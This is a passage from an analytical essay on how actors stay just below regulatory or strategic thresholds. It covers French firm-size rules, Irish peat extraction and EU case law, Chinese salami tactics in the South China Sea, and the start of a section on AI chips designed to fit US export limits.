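This finding most weakens the estimate by Gourio and Roys, because they fitted their model to the gap between 49 and 50 in declared sizes. A firm that employs 53 people but declares 49 has not given up any output. Nobody has corrected Gourio and Roys's figures directly, since the rebuilt records begin two years after their data end, but there is little reason to think that employers reported more carefully in the 1990s.

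Their idea of a one-off cost has better support. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms understating their size were more likely than others to be reaching 50 employees for the first time. Ten years later, the understating firms were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more. Many firms apparently delay first declaring a fiftieth employee, though they may already have hired that person.

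Garicano and colleagues' stronger defence is that they got similar results from the social security data, because they estimate the cost from the lower line in the firm-size distribution above 50 employees, not from the peak at 49. Askenazy and colleagues see no clear break in those data, and also object that the cost model assumes firms above the threshold obey the law. If half of those firms have no works council, their size can't reflect the full cost of having one.

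Complying with the duties costs firms money. Firms declaring 40 to 49 employees made profits of about €6,400 per employee, compared with about €5,300 for those just above the threshold. For a firm of 50 people, the difference is €55,000 a year, of which Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 to works councils and profit-sharing. But much of that money goes to the workers, so a loss to the owner isn't necessarily a loss to the economy. The researchers did not produce their own estimate of the national cost, partly because a manager may hide employees to protect their own authority or avoid paperwork they dislike, even if the firm would lose little by complying.

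Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) re-examined the social security data in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, a paper for France Stratégie, a research body attached to the prime minister's office. They found no marked peak just below 50 employees in any year from 2015 to 2022. On logarithmic scales, however, there were slightly more firms with 30 to 49 employees than expected, an excess of about 4,370 in an average year. If all these extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018.

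Growth rates also suggest that some firms avoid reaching 50 employees. Larger firms are usually more likely to reach the next multiple of ten, but between 2015 and 2018 only 39% of firms with 46 to 49 employees reached 50, compared with 40% of firms with 36 to 39 that reached 40 and 48% of firms with 56 to 59 that reached 60. Mikayelyan and colleagues conclude that the threshold may discourage growth from as few as 30 employees, but they call the effect modest. Their estimate assumes that firm sizes would otherwise follow a straight line, and something other than labour law might explain the bulge just below 50.

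Mikayelyan and colleagues also looked for signs that firms were expanding in ways that kept their headcount down. Firms near 50 employees were not unusually likely to join or create a group of companies, buy machines instead of hiring, or take on apprentices and trainees, who don't count towards the threshold. Splitting a firm into subsidiaries doesn't always avoid the threshold, because a court or a collective agreement can treat related companies as a single "economic and social unit" and add up their staff. The researchers had no suitable data on subcontracting, so firms may still have used it to stay below 50.

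Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, explain how a threshold can affect firms far from it and argue that estimates of local bunching miss most of the effect. Suppose that each year 10% of small firms become large and 10% of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms are large. If a threshold deters one in five of the small firms that would have grown, only 8% of small firms become large each year, and the share of large firms settles at 44%. The missing large firms would not all have been just above the threshold, because a firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base.

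Jysmä and colleagues studied Finland, where until 2009 firms with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. They estimate that the tax reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and that the shortage extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold. Using only data from before Finland abolished the higher rate, they also predicted how firm sizes would be distributed without it. The actual distribution afterwards was close to the prediction.

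The Finnish result makes a long-range effect in France more plausible, and it shows that a missing peak doesn't prove a threshold is harmless. It isn't enough to support the figure of 3.4% of GDP, which also requires rigid wages and firms that obey the law. On present evidence, the French threshold probably holds back some firms, but by much less than the peak at 49 suggested.

### Five years above the threshold

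France had already changed its rules by the time Askenazy and colleagues published their results. Supporters of the PACTE law of May 2019 had cited the high cost estimates to justify softening the thresholds. The law grouped many duties at 11, 50 and 250 employees, and raised the threshold for some duties from 20 to 50, including the duty to provide a place for staff to eat. Under a new rule, a firm has crossed a threshold only after reaching or exceeding it for "five consecutive calendar years", in the wording quoted by the law firm Soulier Avocats.

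The five-year rule took effect in January 2020. Works councils have merged with other staff bodies, and the rule doesn't cover the wider powers that the merged body gains at 50 employees. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a firm has a year to comply with those once it has been above 50 employees for 12 consecutive months.

For the duties it covers, the five-year rule helps a firm that temporarily takes on extra people for one large order. It also gives firms a new way to avoid the threshold, because one calendar year below it restarts the count. A firm could employ 52 people for four years, 49 in the fifth and 52 for another four. It would be above the threshold in eight years out of nine without ever becoming subject to these duties.

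In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, some deputies warned that employers would drop below the threshold in some years to reset the counter, and proposed shortening the period to three years. Another amendment published there would have required three consecutive years below the threshold before a firm's duties ended. Under the final law, the duties still begin after five years at or above the threshold and end after one year below it.

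Firms would now find it harder to reset the count by reporting a false headcount. Since 2018 the agencies that collect social security contributions have sent employers an official headcount based on their payroll declarations, and most of the thresholds in the PACTE law use that headcount. An employer who wanted a year below 50 would generally have to employ fewer people or use workers who are excluded from the headcount.

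The peak just below 50 employees in the tax returns has become smaller. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to those declaring 48 or 49 rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.52 in 2022. The new law may have made employers less anxious about declaring 50, but the ratio had already reached 0.45 in 2019, before the five-year rule applied. The official headcounts are another possible cause, since an employer who has just received one may copy it into the tax return.

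The social security data show no effect of the law up to 2022. The surplus of firms with 30 to 49 employees was 4,137 in 2018 and 4,792 in 2022, with no sustained fall. Firms of all sizes grew faster after the change, but growth did not increase more among firms just below 50 employees than among the rest. Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute the faster growth mainly to a strong job market. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not have completed its five years until the end of 2024, so these data stop too early to show whether firms cut staff in the fifth year to restart the count.

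## Irish peat bogs and projects split to avoid environmental review

Damage to a landscape adds up across projects, unlike the effects of French firms stopping at 49 employees, where the rules apply to each firm separately. By the late 1990s, dozens of companies were digging peat in Ireland. None of their projects had gone through the environmental review that European law required for harmful developments, because the Irish government asked for one only above 50 hectares.

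### Reviews for large projects only

The review is an environmental impact assessment. A developer describes a project, its main effects and the measures that would reduce them, and the authorities consider this and the public's comments before deciding whether to allow it. A 1985 European directive requires an assessment for any project likely to have significant effects because of its "nature, size or location". It makes assessment compulsory for some types of project. For others, which at first included all peat extraction and forestry planting, it lets each country set thresholds.

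Peat extraction begins with drainage. As the bog dries, the mosses that form peat give way to dry-ground plants and then trees. The bog also shrinks and its surface starts to slope, so water runs off faster, which dries it further. Drained bogs also release carbon. The European Commission (2024) cites a UN estimate that Ireland's degraded peatlands emit the equivalent of 21.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

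Ireland's threshold for peat was absolute, so no authority could require an assessment of a 49-hectare site, however valuable the bog. For quarries producing stone, gravel, sand or clay, the threshold was only 5 hectares, and councils could require an assessment below it. New forests needed an assessment above 200 hectares until 1996, and above 70 hectares after that. Under an aggregation rule, the forestry total included any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. Like the American rule for cash deposits, it did not combine the activity of different people.

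### The 1999 judgment

The Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). The Commission's main example for peat was Clonfinane, a 187-hectare bog in County Tipperary that the authorities had designated as scientifically important after a 1983 survey. A peat project began there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. In July 1996 the Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve Clonfinane and the bog next to it. By the time anyone asked that year whether the project needed an assessment, it already covered more than 50 hectares.

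The Irish government replied that one example proved little and that the Commission had not shown any actual abuse of the thresholds. It also argued that conservation law already protected the most valuable bogs. In a statement recorded by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1997), the government had cited a Commission report which found that Ireland assessed a comparatively high proportion of development because its thresholds were stricter than those of member states generally. That may well have been true of development as a whole, but Ireland did not deny that it had assessed no peat projects.

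The Court ruled against Ireland for two reasons. First, Ireland based its thresholds only on size, although a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It could have set several thresholds for different kinds of project and location. Second, Ireland did not account for cumulative effects. The Court held that a country may not set a threshold so high that practically every project of one type is exempt, unless all the exempt projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. Irish peat extraction failed that test because small operators had mechanised and greatly intensified their work, causing what the Court called the "unremitting loss" of bogs that mattered for conservation.

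The Court also held that a country using size thresholds must make sure that developers cannot defeat the directive by splitting projects. The Commission did not have to prove that any developer had done so. The judges reasoned that a defect in the wording of the Irish law was enough, because the directive is meant to prevent damage. The judgment is good evidence that the threshold was badly designed but weak evidence of gaming, since nobody showed the Court a cluster of peat sites just under 50 hectares.

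### When several sites count as one project

A ban on splitting is meant to stop a developer from presenting one project as several smaller ones. It works only if the authorities can tell where a project ends, which is often unclear for a wind farm or a peat works.

To decide whether activities belong together, judges have mostly looked for practical connections between them. Justice Siobhán Phelan (2022) reviewed several examples in *Harte Peat Limited v The Environmental Protection Agency*. In 2014 an Irish court treated a wind farm and its later link to the electricity grid as one project, because turbines are useless without a grid connection. In a case about greenhouse gas permits, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a coal store was part of a power station 800 metres away, across a public road, because the station needed the coal and a conveyor belt linked the two.

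Developers sometimes want their work treated as one large project instead of several small ones. In a German case, the CJEU accepted that repeated dredging of a river could be a single operation. If so, the consent given in 1994, before the deadline for applying the EU's habitats law, would cover later dredging without a new assessment. Two Irish peat companies made a similar argument and lost because they had never had consent for any of their digging.

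Since 1992 a separate Irish law has required a licence from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for commercial peat extraction that "involves an area exceeding 50 hectares". Harte Peat, which supplies peat to mushroom growers, had dug out one part of a bog in County Westmeath, to a depth of 5 metres in places, and then moved across the road to another part. Whether it exceeded the limit depended on which land a court counted. The company was then digging on 26.5 hectares, and the extraction area in its licence application was about 49. The whole site in that application was 73 hectares, and the company's bog holdings in three counties came to about 150.

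Phelan counted the land on both sides of the road, along with drains, access roads and storage areas, because it was a single bog with shared drainage. Otherwise, she reasoned, a company could work hundreds or thousands of hectares as separate sites of less than 50 hectares each. She left out the company's land in the other two counties, where nobody was extracting peat and there was no evidence of a connection by water. She granted the EPA an injunction to stop the extraction.

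The Court of Appeal disagreed about the injunction. Justice Mary Faherty (2024), in *The Environmental Protection Agency v Harte Peat Ltd*, noted that the law allowed the EPA to stop only an activity that "is being carried on". When the EPA applied in March 2021, the company was digging only the 26.5 hectares. Faherty accepted that links between sites can help decide whether a company needs a licence. She also said the EPA could have succeeded by showing that the company had worked its land in a series of pieces below the threshold, because a court could then infer that it was trying to avoid oversight. The EPA had not shown this. The site may have been small for another reason, because the EPA's 2019 settlement with the company had barred digging outside three agreed areas.

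Although the company won, the court held in the same judgment that the company could not lawfully dig without planning permission, because extraction on the scale it proposed required an impact assessment.

Developers often have honest reasons to work in phases. Phelan herself observed that a commercial peat company is likely to work one area at a time. Harte Peat's licence application openly proposed to dig mainly at one site, which would close within 8 to 10 years, and to continue at another for 18 to 20. An authority that sees the whole plan at the start can assess all of it. Phasing becomes a problem when a developer submits each phase as though no others will follow.

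A test based on physical links treats honest and evasive developers alike. That would be unfair in a criminal law such as the American ban on structuring, but here, developers whose sites are added together usually only need an assessment or a licence application. The harm to a bog is also the same whatever the reason for dividing the work. Faherty's alternative test reintroduces the question of purpose, and a company's intent is difficult to prove.

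Parliament has since changed the wording that decided the appeal. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Environment (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 2026*, the EPA can seek an order against an activity that "has been, is being or is likely to be carried on or continued". The change took effect on 8 May 2026, and the EPA told a parliamentary committee that the new wording would help particularly where there was evidence of project splitting, according to Agriland's *Enforcement action on illegal peat extraction 'not being taken'* (2026). A company that finishes one 40-hectare pit and opens another should now find it harder to argue that only the second pit should be counted.

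### Many small sites with different owners

Rules against splitting a project don't help when the small projects were never part of a larger one. The clearest example in the 1999 case came from the Burren, a region of bare limestone in County Clare with rare plants and many ancient remains. A survey found 59 new sites where people had bulldozed the rock level and turned it into pasture. The sites covered 256 hectares, an average of a little over 4 hectares each, while the Irish threshold for land reclamation was 100 hectares. Ireland objected that the survey was incomplete and that 250 hectares was not significant in a region of about 30,000, but the CJEU found that the clearances, considered together, were likely to have significant effects.

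The judgment contained no evidence that the people clearing the land had coordinated. Most of them probably had no need to think about the threshold, since their sites were so far below it. The harm accumulated across their sites, and harm from AI systems can accumulate in the same way if each incident is too small to report.

Suppose a company owns a 120-hectare bog and applies to dig it as three sites of 40 hectares, in a country that requires an environmental assessment for sites of 50 hectares or more. A ban on splitting projects lets the council add the sites together and require an assessment. Now suppose that six unrelated families each own and dig 20 hectares of the bog instead. The damage to the bog may be just as great, but no family has broken the ban, because none has divided a project and none controls what the others do.

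The council would need a rule based on the bog rather than the applicant. It could set a lower threshold for sensitive places, limit the total area the owners may dig between them, or consider neighbouring sites when it judges each application. These rules can also be unfair. If the council considers cumulative effects one application at a time, it might approve the first four families and refuse the fifth because of damage the others caused.

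Cost is the main objection to bringing small sites under review. In the 1999 case, Ireland argued that assessing a very small area would cost so much compared with the likely return that it would end all extraction there, including the traditional cutting of turf for household fuel. The argument is strong for households, and the Commission accepted that hand-cutting fell outside the directive. It is weaker for companies, because a council can first check whether a site is likely to cause significant harm and require a full assessment only if it is. Even so, Carol Nolan, a member of parliament from the Irish midlands, calls the combined requirements "death by a thousand regulatory cuts", since a small company may have to deal with planning rules, a habitats assessment and perhaps a licence.

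Ireland adopted some of these measures in 2001. It lowered the threshold for a compulsory assessment from 50 to 30 hectares (the EU threshold is now 150) and ended the exemption from planning permission for new sites above 10 hectares. Councils also had to require an assessment for a smaller project if they thought it likely to have significant effects. But the new rules applied to "new or extended" extraction, and an operator could keep the old exemption if drainage of the bog had begun before 21 January 2002. Parliament removed that exemption in 2011 and gave operators until September 2012 to comply. In 2019 ministers issued regulations that took larger peat sites out of the planning system and left them to the EPA, but the High Court struck the regulations down within months.

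### Extraction below 50 hectares today

Small commercial sites have not had a general exemption since 2012, but many operate without permission. In *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, from June 2026, the European Commission acknowledges that Ireland changed its law after the 1999 judgment but criticizes it for failing to enforce the changes. Since 2020 the state-owned peat company, Bord na Móna, has stopped cutting, and the EPA has acted against private sites of more than 50 hectares, some of which have halted work. The Commission found that significant cutting continues without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and it is taking Ireland back to court.

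The 50-hectare threshold no longer determines when assessment begins, but it has kept much of its effect because it now separates sites the EPA can act against directly from those it must leave mainly to county councils. An operator digging 45 hectares without planning permission is breaking the law, but has much less reason to expect enforcement than one digging more than 50.

In *Large Scale Illegal Peat Extraction* (2025), the EPA reported that it was investigating 38 large operations in seven counties. By June 2026 it had evidence of extraction at six more bogs. It had shared its intelligence with the seven councils, judged their replies inadequate and told them in draft directions to prepare enforcement plans. Agriland reported that only Longford responded with a well-reasoned plan and began to act. The EPA can still issue formal directions to the others, though enforcement is politically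 unpopular in some places. The Irish Times' *Illegal peat extraction in 44 bogs countrywide* (2026) reported that members of parliament had complained that families were being driven out of business.

Extraction has probably slowed. The Irish Times' *Ireland has no known legal commercial peat extraction* (2026) reported that Ireland exported almost a million tonnes of peat in 2020 but less than 400,000 tonnes in each of the three years to 2025. The 2025 total was 371,884 tonnes, worth nearly €40 million, but this was higher than in either of the previous two years. Exports are only a rough guide to the loss of bog, since they leave out peat used in Ireland and may include peat dug in earlier years. Tonnage is also a poor measure of the area dug. According to the EPA's evidence against Harte Peat, digging deep with excavators yields far more peat from the same land than milling the surface,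 and leaves a bog that is unlikely to regenerate.

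## Territory taken in small steps in the South China Sea

In the South China Sea, China has gained control over reefs and waters that the Philippines also claims, mostly through steps that Manila and its ally, the United States, did not think worth a fight. It is much harder to establish whether Beijing designed those steps to stay below the point at which the two allies would fight. An Irish peat company can look up the area at which the environmental regulator may act against it, but a government that wants a disputed reef has to guess how much its rival will tolerate, and the rival may not know either.

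### How small steps wear down a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to swim sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. Each move differs little from the one before, and soon the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

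Schelling's explanation is that the limits of commitments are vague. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so its promise to defend the border doesn't cover the smallest trespasses. Usually nobody knows exactly how large a trespass would trigger a response, but a rival can find out by probing. It stops a convoy or flies over the border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident or blames a subordinate, which lets it retreat without visibly backing down. Otherwise, it treats the incident as a precedent and repeats it on a larger scale.

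Political scientists call each completed step a fait accompli, a change made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then accept or take on the burden of reversing. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, Dan Altman of Georgia State University found that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, and obtained it through publicly declared threats only 13 times. The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports that he found 65 cases since 1945 in which a state used limited force to take a limited area. In his thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, he found that about two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 involved places where the border was ambiguous or islands that lay awkwardly between two countries.

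These counts show that states that gain land usually take it rather than demand it. They are weaker evidence of how often a small seizure benefits the state that makes it in the long run. Because they cover only land, they would also miss most of the patrols and floating barriers China has used to extend its control at sea.

### The defender's arithmetic

Suppose a country can stop a rival's step only through a confrontation in which it would lose 10 units of value, while each step it allows takes away 1 unit. Resisting any one step would leave the country 9 units worse off, so it lets the step pass. After twenty such decisions, each of them sensible, it has lost 20 units, twice what it would have lost in a confrontation at the start.

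That comparison assumes that one confrontation would have ended the whole series. If the rival tried again each time, the country would lose 200 by resisting all twenty steps and save only 20. The comparison also assumes that the country knows at the first step that nineteen more are coming. If it puts the chance of that at 30%, and otherwise expects the rival to stop, resisting saves 6.7 on average (1 for certain, plus a 30% chance of another 19), which is less than the 10 lost in a confrontation. The chance would have to exceed about 47% for resistance to make sense.

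Each further step makes the pattern clearer but leaves the defender less to save. After the rival has taken eleven of twenty slices, even a defender certain of losing the other nine would do better to give them up, unless it also has a reputation to protect elsewhere.

Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) puts similar considerations into a formal model in which one state decides whether to take a step and its rival then decides whether to accept it or retaliate. The model yields five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliation would hurt the rival, the step is hard to reverse, the step is easy to carry out, the rival has little fear of further steps, and the state taking them expects more gains. A government can influence several of these conditions at once by warning of escalation, which raises the 10 in the example, and describing its aims as limited, which lowers the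 30%.

Sometimes a state should seize territory even though it expects punishment, because the gain is large and its rival is unlikely to reverse it. Maass uses this reasoning to explain why Russia seized Crimea in 2014 even though it could be almost certain of sanctions.

Maass's most detailed example is the American takeover of Spanish Florida. President James Madison sent agents to stir up local rebellions there, then used the disorder to justify annexing the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured most of the remaining Spanish forts, and President James Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain was struggling with revolts across Latin America and could not sustain a war as well, so it agreed to give up Florida in 1819. Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, so they illustrate how the five conditions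 can work but can't be used to estimate how often salami tactics succeed.

### Scarborough Shoal and the artificial islands

China claims almost the whole South China Sea, including waters in its neighbours' exclusive economic zones, where a coastal state has rights to the fish and seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reef and rocks around a lagoon, lies about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island of Luzon. In April 2012 the crew of a Philippine warship found Chinese fishing boats there with giant clams and coral on board. Before the crew could make any arrests, two ships from a civilian Chinese agency sailed between the warship and the fishing boats.

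The stand-off lasted until June, when the Philippine ships left under what Manila and Washington understood to be an agreement for both sides to withdraw. Beijing denied making one. Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled access to the lagoon ever since.

The stand-off reversed the two countries' positions without either side firing a shot. Schelling distinguishes between deterring an opponent from starting something and compelling an opponent to undo it. Compelling is generally harder because the side making the threat has to move first. Before the stand-off, China would have had to push the Philippines out of the shoal, but afterwards any Philippine attempt to return in force would have looked like the start of the fighting.

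Late in 2013, Chinese dredgers began to pump sand onto reefs that China already occupied in the Spratly Islands. In about two years they turned seven reefs into some 13 square kilometres of land. Three of the new islands have runways that can take military aircraft. Chinese officials stressed civilian uses such as search and rescue, and President Xi Jinping said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands. American officials have since reported missiles on them.

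Each load of sand changed very little, so there was no obvious day when another government should have acted. The finished islands also meet Maass's condition about reversal far better than the ships at Scarborough do. A patrol ends when the ships go home, but removing an island with a runway would require force or China's agreement.

China rejects this description. A coast guard spokesman said in December 2026 that China has "indisputable sovereignty" over the islands and their adjacent waters, in a statement carried by the state-run Global Times (*CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel*, 2026). On that view, the Chinese ships at Scarborough are enforcing Chinese law and the Philippine ships are the intruders. In 2016, an international tribunal in The Hague rejected the legal basis for China's broadest claim, but China refuses to recognise the ruling. The tribunal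 had no power to decide who owns the rocks at Scarborough, so that question is still open.

China can also point to a fait accompli by the Philippines. In 1999 the Philippine navy deliberately ran an old landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, another reef that both countries claim, without China's consent. It has kept sailors on board ever since. The Philippines has the better legal case, because the tribunal found that the shoal is under water at high tide and within the Philippine economic zone. The grounding still fits Maass's definition of a fait accompli, which doesn't depend on who is in the right.

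### Second Thomas Shoal and the president's red line

China surrounds the shoal with ships and demands that Manila remove the Sierra Madre. Seizing the ship would be risky because it is still a commissioned warship and the United States has had a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines since 1951. Obstructing the boats that bring food and water is safer. Schelling compared this kind of pressure to a landlord turning off the water and electricity instead of throwing his tenants out. Nothing dramatic happens on any one day, and the tenants seem partly to blame for their discomfort because they refuse to leave.

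On 31 May 2024, at a security conference in Singapore, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. described an unusually specific threshold that required both a death and intent. He said that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war and almost certainly a red line.

Seventeen days later, Chinese coast guard personnel armed with knives and axes stopped Philippine navy boats on their way to the Sierra Madre. They rammed and punctured the boats and took rifles. One Filipino sailor lost a thumb, but nobody died. Marcos called the action deliberate and illegal but said it was not an armed attack, and neither Manila nor Washington invoked the treaty.

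The sequence does not prove that Beijing calibrated its violence to Marcos's words. Chinese water cannon had already injured Filipino crew members in March, before he spoke, and nobody had died then either. Ramming small boats is also a poor way to limit injuries, and an officer ordered to stay safely short of a death would probably have chosen another method. Philippine officials themselves disagreed about intent at first. The president's executive secretary said the clash was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, and the defence secretary contradicted him a few days later.

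The Colombian purchasing records were persuasive because the legal limit moved every January and the spike moved with it. There is no similar test of whether Marcos's red line affected how Chinese crews behaved. The evidence would be stronger if he had set the line at serious injury and the crews had then put away their blades, or if someone had obtained the crews' orders. The most violent clash at the shoal in years came after he spoke. By setting the line at a death, he may have suggested that lesser injuries would bring only a protest, although the clash might well have happened without his remark.

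In July 2024 China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement for supplying the Sierra Madre, and supply runs became calmer. Violence returned on 20 July 2026. According to the Philippine military, cited in ABC News' *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor* (2026), eight Chinese personnel in an inflatable boat approached the ship to take pictures and video. The military said that when Filipino sailors in two rubber boats asked them to back away, one of the Chinese crew struck a sailor on the head with a wooden baton. China's coast guard said the Philippine boats had rammed its vessel and their crews had attacked with paddles and poles. A short video released by Manila shows the Chinese boat chasing the sailors and its crew striking at them, but it doesn't show what happened before the recording began.

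The response was again diplomatic. Each government summoned the other's ambassador, a relatively rare step, according to Ynet's *Chinese coast guard hits Philippine sailor in South China Sea clash* (2026). China said it had allowed the Philippines to evacuate the injured man on humanitarian grounds. That wording implies that the Philippines needed China's permission, so the evacuation could serve as a small precedent. Chi's *Rubio cites US Coast Guard role after Ayungin baton attack* (2026) reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said a US Coast Guard vessel had helped with the evacuation.

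### More ships at Scarborough, but no island

The best measurements of gradual pressure come from Scarborough Shoal. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, used ships' tracking signals to count Chinese coast guard patrols there in ship-days (one ship present for one day). The total rose from 516 in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, and reached 933 in the first six months of 2026. On an average day, one or two Chinese coast guard ships were near the shoal in 2024, and about five were there in early 2026. Philippine government ships averaged 43 ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 156 for the Chinese coast guard.

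No single extra ship would justify a confrontation, but together the ships now cover every approach to the shoal within about 30 nautical miles. The figures are approximate because ships can switch off their tracking signals. Satellite images of one encounter in May 2026 showed vessels that were missing from the tracking data.

China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal in September 2025 and installed two buoys the following month. In May 2026, a floating platform measuring 6 metres by 6 metres appeared in the lagoon. Manila protested, Chinese officials called it a temporary research facility, and it was gone by 17 June. The episode closely resembles a probe as Schelling describes it, small and easy to withdraw, with an innocent explanation ready, but it is also consistent with the platform having been a temporary research facility.

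Sato observes that China has done all this without permanent construction or land reclamation at Scarborough, the traditional red lines there. Those lines seem to have influenced Beijing more than the one Marcos drew. China built up seven reefs in the Spratlys within a couple of years but has built nothing permanent at Scarborough in the fourteen years since it took control. In 2016, President Barack Obama reportedly warned Xi against building there. Beijing may also have other reasons for holding back, such as not needing an island when its ships already control the approaches.

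### Miscalculation and new alliances

Small steps sometimes provoke the response they were meant to avoid. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had been taking such steps in Cuba for a long time before the missile crisis of 1962, apparently without realising that American patience was limited. He also suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to bring in the United States. *Taking Territory*, Altman's study of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, finds that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Altman also argues that domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers often lie behind these seizures, which is a reason not to assume that every step is part of a plan.

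The collision near Scarborough in August 2025 showed that the people giving orders may have little control over what happens at sea. A Chinese navy destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship were chasing a smaller Philippine vessel when they ran into each other, crushing the coast guard ship's bow. If the destroyer had hit the Philippine vessel instead, Filipinos might have died, and both governments would have had to decide whether the act was wilful.

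Chinese pressure has also brought the Philippines closer to other countries. In 2023 Marcos gave American forces access to four more bases, and the following year his government signed an agreement with Japan that lets Japanese and Philippine troops train on each other's territory. Chinese and Philippine warships faced each other near Scarborough in June 2026, just as a joint exercise that included the United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand was ending (Zheng, 2026, *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*). American and Philippine ships patrolled together near the shoal later that month. Beijing complained that the patrols undermined regional stability (Zhang, 2026, *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal*).

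These alliances hurt China, and they count against the idea that salami tactics have very few drawbacks. But they have not reversed any of its gains, and Chinese patrols at Scarborough grew fastest after most of the new agreements were in place. Maass's model predicts this when a state expects to be punished but doesn't expect anyone to push it back. The alliances may still have discouraged larger steps, such as seizing the Sierra Madre, but no one can observe what China would have done without them.

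### What a defender can do

One traditional answer is a tripwire, a force too small to win a battle but placed so that an attacker can't avoid hitting it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Slack argues that a few soldiers stationed in a threatened country constrain the government that sent them, because nationalist feeling at home would make it hard to ignore their loss. The sailors on the Sierra Madre serve a similar purpose for Manila, and China has not tried to take the ship in more than 25 years. But a tripwire guards only against the act that would set it off, and it gives the other side a reason to do everything short of that act, such as blocking supply boats. An American crew on the Sierra Madre would be a stronger tripwire, but it would also involve Washington in every scuffle at the shoal.

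A defender can instead keep its threshold uncertain. Schelling suggested that a country which can't build reliable tripwires might do well to gain a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", so that a rival can never be sure a small step is safe. Regulators use random audits in a similar but milder way. A navy that wants such a reputation sometimes has to actually overreact, and misjudging this against a nuclear power could be disastrous. Uncertainty can also encourage a rival to probe. Maass (2025), in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, quotes the strategist Bruno Tertrais, who thinks that red lines often fail because the other side doesn't understand what would trigger a response. The American treaty commitment has this weakness. Washington restated it in November 2026, as Oliquino (2026) reported in *US reaffirms ‘ironclad’ defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions*, but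 it covers an "armed attack", and neither ally has specified whether the use of axes or batons could count as one.

A defender can avoid the choice between war and doing nothing by matching each step with a response of similar size. In the earlier example, resisting was irrational because it meant a loss of 10. If a response means a loss of only 0.5 and saves a slice worth 1, the defender should use it every time. In September 2023 the Philippine coast guard cut a floating barrier that China had strung across an entrance to the Scarborough lagoon, and no serious escalation followed. But China has put out barriers since then, and it can replace them as easily as the Philippines can cut them. The same problem arises with patrols, since the Philippines increased its own at Scarborough by 43% in a year and still fell further behind China in absolute numbers.

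The other side may also treat a measured response as a new provocation. On 5 December 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship used water cannon on a Philippine coast guard ship east of the Pratas Islands. China's spokesman said the Philippine crew had ignored repeated warnings and deliberately approached a Chinese research vessel. Manila and Washington protested against the use of water cannon and other dangerous manoeuvres, according to ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026).

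Since 2023 the Philippines has also published videos of such encounters and taken journalists on patrols. In terms of Maass's conditions, this makes it harder for China to pass off a step as an accident, and it gives foreign governments a reason to expect more steps. The campaign costs little and has probably helped Manila win support abroad. The number of Chinese ships has risen steeply since it began, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Publicity can also limit the options of the government that uses it, because voters who have watched a sailor being hit on the head may demand more than a diplomatic note.

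Maass proposes changing the law. He argues that current international law is clear about armed force but leaves room for aggressive acts short of war, which strategists call the gray zone. States would first agree on a legal definition of gray zone aggression, then criminalize its methods, and finally set up ways to share intelligence and enforce the law across borders. He wants to make these methods difficult and unreliable from the outset, because threatening to punish them afterwards leaves the defender with the same unattractive choice as before.

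This could work fairly well against sabotage or disguised fishing fleets, whose participants depend on secrecy and might fear arrest. It is less promising against a coast guard that operates openly and cites its own country's law. China already disregards the 2016 ruling, and a new definition would need broad support to have more effect. Even a more modest set of rules has been difficult to agree on. China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have been negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea for more than two decades, and in October 2026 Marcos doubted that they could finish it by November (Ayeng, 2026, *Marcos*).

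## AI chips built to fit export limits

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. The United States publishes the performance figures at which such chips need an export licence for China, and Nvidia has twice brought out chips for Chinese customers that fall just below those figures. Its intentions are much easier to establish than those of the Chinese crews at Second Thomas Shoal, who may have been trying to stay just short of killing someone.

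### Two conditions in 2022

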